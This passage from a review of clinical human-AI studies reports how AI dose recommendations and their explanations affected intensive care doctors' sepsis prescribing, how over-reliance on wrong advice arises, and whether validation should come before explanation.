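Every doctor used all four displays, each for different patients. Different doctors saw the same patient with different displays, so the researchers could compare how the displays affected the doses they chose.

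| Display | Average change in fluid (mL per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Past clinicians' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are measured against the doses doctors chose from the patient's data alone. Both AI displays had a statistically clear effect, but showing past clinicians' doses did not. A change of 90 mL per hour would add up to more than two litres over a day, so the effect of the advice was large enough to matter. Adding the explanation made almost no further difference to the dose, and doctors spent about as long on each patient with or without it.

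The measure counts a change in either direction. It shows that doctors prescribed differently after seeing the advice, but not whether they moved towards it or whether the patient would have done better.

Recommending a higher dose than doctors usually chose also made prescriptions vary more between doctors, while recommending a lower one made them vary less. One possible reason is that only some doctors were willing to increase the dose. A hospital that installs such a system to make care more uniform could therefore make it less uniform for some patients.

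Doctors rated the explanation's usefulness low, at about 2 out of 5 on average. Neither their individual ratings nor their general attitude to AI was clearly related to how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are an unreliable way to evaluate explanations. Developers should therefore be cautious about choosing a display by asking doctors which one they prefer.

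Nagendran and colleagues suggest two possible reasons the explanation had so little effect. The recommendation may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go, or doctors may soon have settled into a habit of using or ignoring the explanation. Several doctors also found the listed variables physiologically implausible.

A simpler possible reason is that the explanation, like the chart in the 24-clinician study, showed how the program had grouped the patient, not why it chose the dose. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for the assigned state. The result is strong evidence against this kind of chart, but much weaker evidence against explanations that compare treatments.

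### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated ward

The same research group then ran a more realistic test with explanations designed for reinforcement learning. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. They could examine a mannequin, read the chart and question a nurse, played by a member of the research team.

The doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their doses. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. The researchers had written all six recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe. One of the unsafe ones was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

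Four explanations appeared beside each recommendation:

- a sentence on how much higher the recommended treatment's Q-value was than the alternatives'
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important input variables
- the three past cases that had most influenced the policy's training

Festor and colleagues report that doctors stopped the unsafe advice in 83% of cases and the safe advice in 29%. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have alerted them to the danger. In the remaining 8%, about 6 of the 76 unsafe cases, the doctor neither stopped the advice nor asked for help. Two junior doctors changed their minds and let the unsafe advice through when the nurse argued for it.

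Rejecting advice didn't always mean being unaffected by it. The researchers measured influence as:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a doctor first chooses 100 mL per hour, the system recommends 300, and the doctor settles on 150, the influence is 50/200, or 0.25. Influence was not clearly lower for unsafe advice than for safe advice, so doctors can refuse a dangerous dose and still move part of the way towards it. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a senior opinion, which offers some protection in hospitals where a senior doctor is available at night.

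*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulation to study whether doctors looked at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. If explanations help people catch bad advice, a doctor should read the explanation, notice that it doesn't justify the dose, and reject the dose. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the 38 doctors looked and produced usable data for 19 of them.

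Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a clear increase of 37%. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, an increase of 25% that could be due to chance because there were so few doctors. The researchers found no sign that explanations had kept anyone from following bad advice, but they acknowledge that the study was too small to rule this out.

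The study's design limits its conclusion even more than its sample size does. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so doctors couldn't tell from the explanations alone that a dose was dangerous. At most, they might have noticed that the explanations didn't fit the dose. Every recommendation also came with all four explanations, so the study can't show how many unsafe doses the same doctors would have stopped without them.

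Doctors may also look at an explanation without finding it useful. Of the four explanations, the past cases drew the most attention relative to the space they took up. Yet doctors rated their usefulness at 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general. Doctors may have spent longer looking at the past cases because they contained more text than the other displays.

### Over-reliance on wrong advice

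Over-reliance means following a system when its advice is wrong. Explanations could reduce it by exposing bad reasons, or increase it by making bad advice look well founded.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations improve clinicians' choice of antidepressants. The system used machine learning but not reinforcement learning, so the explanations didn't have to account for a sequence of later decisions. In the study, 220 clinicians read written cases, some with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. A choice counted as accurate if it agreed with the consensus of specialists in psychiatric drugs.

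The recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with clinicians choosing alone. Some were deliberately wrong, and according to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations did not protect clinicians from these. They describe a non-medical experiment by Shafti and colleagues that suggests why. Participants moved further towards advice that came with an explanation, but they moved no further when the explanation was good than when it was poor. Participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was sound.

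Clinicians can also over-rely on advice that has no explanation. In a dermatology study that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice. The doctors in the simulated ward did much better, but they worked in their own specialty and the unsafe doses were extreme. *Just Following AI Orders* describes an experiment on mental health emergencies in which participants decided whether to send medical help or the police. Their decisions showed no racial bias without advice, but recommendations from a biased algorithm swayed both clinicians and non-experts.

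Some results are more favourable to explanations. Nagendran and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors who weren't specialists in chest X-rays read them more accurately when advice came with an explanation, but specialists didn't. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, another chest X-ray paper, argues that neither ratings nor final decisions can show whether readers went back to the image to check the AI's output.

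If a system marks a shadow on the left lung in an X-ray, the doctor can check that part of the image, but doctors have no such direct way to check a sepsis recommendation.

### One recommendation or several options

The 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues comes closer to measuring decision quality, because it scored every choice against the five specialists' ratings. But it compared ways of presenting advice rather than explanations of it, and its model did not use reinforcement learning.

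| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given one recommendation did much better than the advice alone. They also did nine percentage points better than physicians without advice, but after correction for multiple comparisons this difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.077). The difference between physicians given one recommendation and those given options to avoid was statistically significant.

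Physicians given a list of options to consider chose those treatments more often than unaided physicians did, and about as often when the list was poor as when it was good. When a list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, the share of physicians choosing those treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The researchers had expected these less direct displays to leave physicians freer to reason for themselves.

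When a single recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment close to it, and these nearby treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt as though someone was watching over their decision. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation left physicians with more effort to spend on the case, and they propose showing the recommendation first and the details on request.

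This is a reason not to try to meet every need for explanation on one screen. Alternatives can be useful, as fellows said when they asked for figures on similar patients, but a list of them takes effort to read and can be wrong. In an earlier paper, Sivaraman and colleagues call the effects of explanations on reliance and performance mixed and inconsistent across studies. They argue that researchers should study how each piece of information affects a clinician's reasoning, as well as whether the clinician accepts the advice.

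### Explanation or validation first

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanations cannot justify individual decisions and that validation should come first. Similarly, doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit, and a plausible mechanism would not make up for a failed trial.

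For feature attribution, the prescribing experiments support the first part of the argument. The AI Clinician's chart didn't show the reason for a dose, and it hardly affected prescribing. Doctors in that experiment also said evidence from randomized trials would matter slightly more to their use of an AI system than observational evidence (3.3 against 3.0 on a 5-point scale).

One reply is that validation measures average performance, while a clinician has to treat one patient. In the records of 6,928 patients, the recommendations of Sivaraman and colleagues' model had an estimated value 2.97 points higher than clinicians' own treatment (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients for whom the plausible treatments varied widely, the difference was −1.43 points (interval −4.21 to 1.83). A hospital that saw only the average would have expected the model to help in these complex cases, where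 clinicians most want advice.

But more detailed validation, rather than an explanation, revealed this weakness. The better lesson is that a hospital should ask for results in the kinds of patients it finds difficult, and that the screen should warn clinicians when a patient belongs to a group in which the system has performed badly. Such a warning is a more useful explanation than a list of laboratory values.

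Validation alone also doesn't help clinicians recognize advice that is unfamiliar but right. Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which clinicians have to separate better ideas from harmful ones without knowing the reasons behind them. With only validation, clinicians must either follow every surprising recommendation, including harmful ones, or reject those that could improve care.

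That is a good argument for wanting explanations, but it doesn't show that current ones improve decisions. The simulated ward study tested whether doctors reject obviously dangerous recommendations, and scoring against expert consensus penalises any treatment that experts don't already favour. Neither method can show whether an explanation helps a doctor accept a better but unfamiliar treatment.

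Explanation and validation also depend on each other, because a trial tests the system together with its display. In the Copenhagen trial of emergency calls, an accurate system achieved little because dispatchers seldom acted on its unexplained alerts. The 228 physicians, however, did better than the advice they were given. Testing the algorithm alone would have been misleading in both cases. Validation should come first because an explanation can't replace it, but researchers should validate the display as well as the algorithm.

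Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment that could separate the effects. It would pair both safe and unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none, for a total of six conditions. A good explanation should lead doctors to reject more of the unsafe advice without rejecting more of the safe advice.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose doctors stop 83% of unsafe recommendations without an explanation and 92% with a good one. Researchers would need about 210 decisions on unsafe recommendations with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each doctor made two such decisions and saw only one display, comparing a good explanation with none would take about 210 doctors, and adding the poor explanation would take another 105. The simulated ward study had 38 doctors, but Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 228 online.
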